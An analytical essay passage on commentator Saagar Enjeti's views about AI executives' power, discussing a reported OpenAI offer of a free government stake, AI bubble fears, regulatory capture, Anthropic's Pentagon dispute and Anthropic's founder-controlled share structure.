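In early June 2026 the economics reporter Jeff Stein revealed that Altman had suggested to the Trump administration that the government become one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. OpenAI would give the government these shares for free. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. Trump then confirmed that he was talking to the heads of the largest AI companies about such stakes. His administration had already taken about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

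Stein discussed the story with Ball and Enjeti in Breaking Points' *6/8/26* (2026). He thought it could become "one of the most dramatic federal interventions in the economy" in modern times. He first described Altman as offering to cede control of OpenAI, but later said Trump had in mind a stake of perhaps 5 or 10 percent and that private owners would stay in charge. The second description fits a small stake much better. The transcript does not label its speakers, so only part of the conversation can safely be attributed to Enjeti. His longest identifiable answer follows a question that addresses him by name.

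Stein was the most worried that AI shares were a bubble. He cited a forthcoming study that found Microsoft was worth 6 percent of American GDP at its peak in 1999, and that Nvidia had recently come close to 20 percent. He added that Microsoft went on to do very well, so a useful technology can still have an absurd share price. The comparison is better evidence of how much wealth now depends on one company than of whether its price is wrong, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and is already very profitable.

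Ball, almost certainly the speaker just before Enjeti, thought AI was a bubble and would also be "extraordinarily transformational". She pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are nearly as good as American ones and far cheaper. If customers can switch easily, AI might become a cheap utility, like electricity, that changes the world without making its American suppliers rich.

Enjeti was less sure. "I go back and forth," he said. He had seen reports that people inside companies hardly used AI, but had also heard of one company that spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's services in a month. OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in billions despite competition from DeepSeek, so he concluded that they had a technological edge, at least for demanding customers. This view is more generous than the one he took in October 2025, and it suggests that he doesn't think AI is merely hype.

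They also disagreed about why Altman would give away part of his company. One of the hosts, probably Ball, thought the obvious explanation was that OpenAI feared a crash and wanted to be sure of a bailout. Stein saw some sense in that but had doubts, because a government that had paid nothing for its shares would have no investment to recover. He leaned towards regulatory capture, in which regulated companies steer the rules to their own advantage. If the government received income from AI shares, or passed it on to citizens, any rule that slowed the companies would reduce the payments, so officials and voters might both lose interest in regulating.

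Enjeti said the offer was about regulation but also about "being too big to fail and entrenching yourself with the government". He said the government might then favour its own companies, "maybe in the future, even banning cheaper Chinese AI". A ban would push customers towards American models, raising the value of OpenAI and of the government's stake in it. The government would therefore have a financial interest in the outcome when its officials decided whether a ban served national security. Businesses that had relied on the cheaper models would have to pay more.

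This is his most specific argument about how an AI company could turn closeness to government into power. It is also a reasonable answer to Stein's doubt, since a government can be reluctant to see an asset become worthless even if it paid nothing for it. But it is still a guess about motive. Stein reported that Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the administration and seemed unenthusiastic about it, so OpenAI's offer doesn't show what the industry wants.

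Stein had the most to say about concentrated wealth. He objected to Trump's suggestion that his own plan resembled one from Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator whose biography Stein was writing. Sanders would take about half of each company and share the gains among all Americans through a public fund. Five percent of a $1 trillion company is $50 billion, or roughly $150 for each American, and the government could pay that only once, by selling the shares. Stein doubted that the sums worked for a citizens' dividend. When one host asked what would happen to society once SpaceX's stock market listing made Musk a trillionaire, Stein repeated Sanders's old warning that democracy struggles to survive extreme inequality. None of the remarks about wealth in that conversation is clearly Enjeti's.

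### Military power and outside limits

AI executives also have some say over how governments fight. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Axios reported that OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon while Trump attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company". The administration later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). An executive can therefore refuse the government, but the government can penalize the company for it. There is no known record of Enjeti's opinion of Anthropic's refusal, or of whether he judges a company that resists the state differently from OpenAI.

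Enjeti is clearer about what he dislikes in the executives' power than about what he would do about it. When Hays suggested that developers pay people near a data centre about $500 a month, Enjeti told TBPN it was "a very good idea", partly because paying cash now would show that the project really made money. According to the description of TBPN's *SaaSpocalypse Cancelled, Palantir’s $17M Jet Bill, WBD x Netflix Latest* (2026), he saw potential benefits in government regulation of children's technology use. In October 2025 he took Sanders's call to break up OpenAI as a sign that the socialist left and the populist right were reaching the same position, although the summary does not record him endorsing the call.

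These are small remedies for the problem he describes. A monthly payment may be fair compensation for noise and higher bills, but it doesn't reduce Trump's dependence on the companies and could increase it, because local residents would also profit from the spending. Anti-monopoly law and regulation, his older preference, would go further, but he has not said in these appearances how he would apply them to OpenAI.

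Some of the executives themselves say they want limits. Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and he called for regulation. Asked who had elected him and Altman, he said nobody had. A year later Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the two would measure progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that companies could easily game that measure.

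These statements count against the idea that every AI executive wants to operate without limits. But limits that companies negotiate among themselves don't come from outside the industry, and a company can ask for regulation in general while opposing the rules that would hurt it most. Anthropic's own structure is awkward for Amodei. Fortune, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), described the company's filing to sell shares to the public. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, so they would win even if every other shareholder opposed them. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control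 ends only once the joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

Amodei could reasonably say that he wants elected governments to restrain him, not investors, who might push for faster releases. The filing protects the company from that pressure but gives the public no say, and the trust offers limited reassurance because its powers can be amended. Where no law applies, seven founders can still outvote everyone who buys Anthropic's shares.
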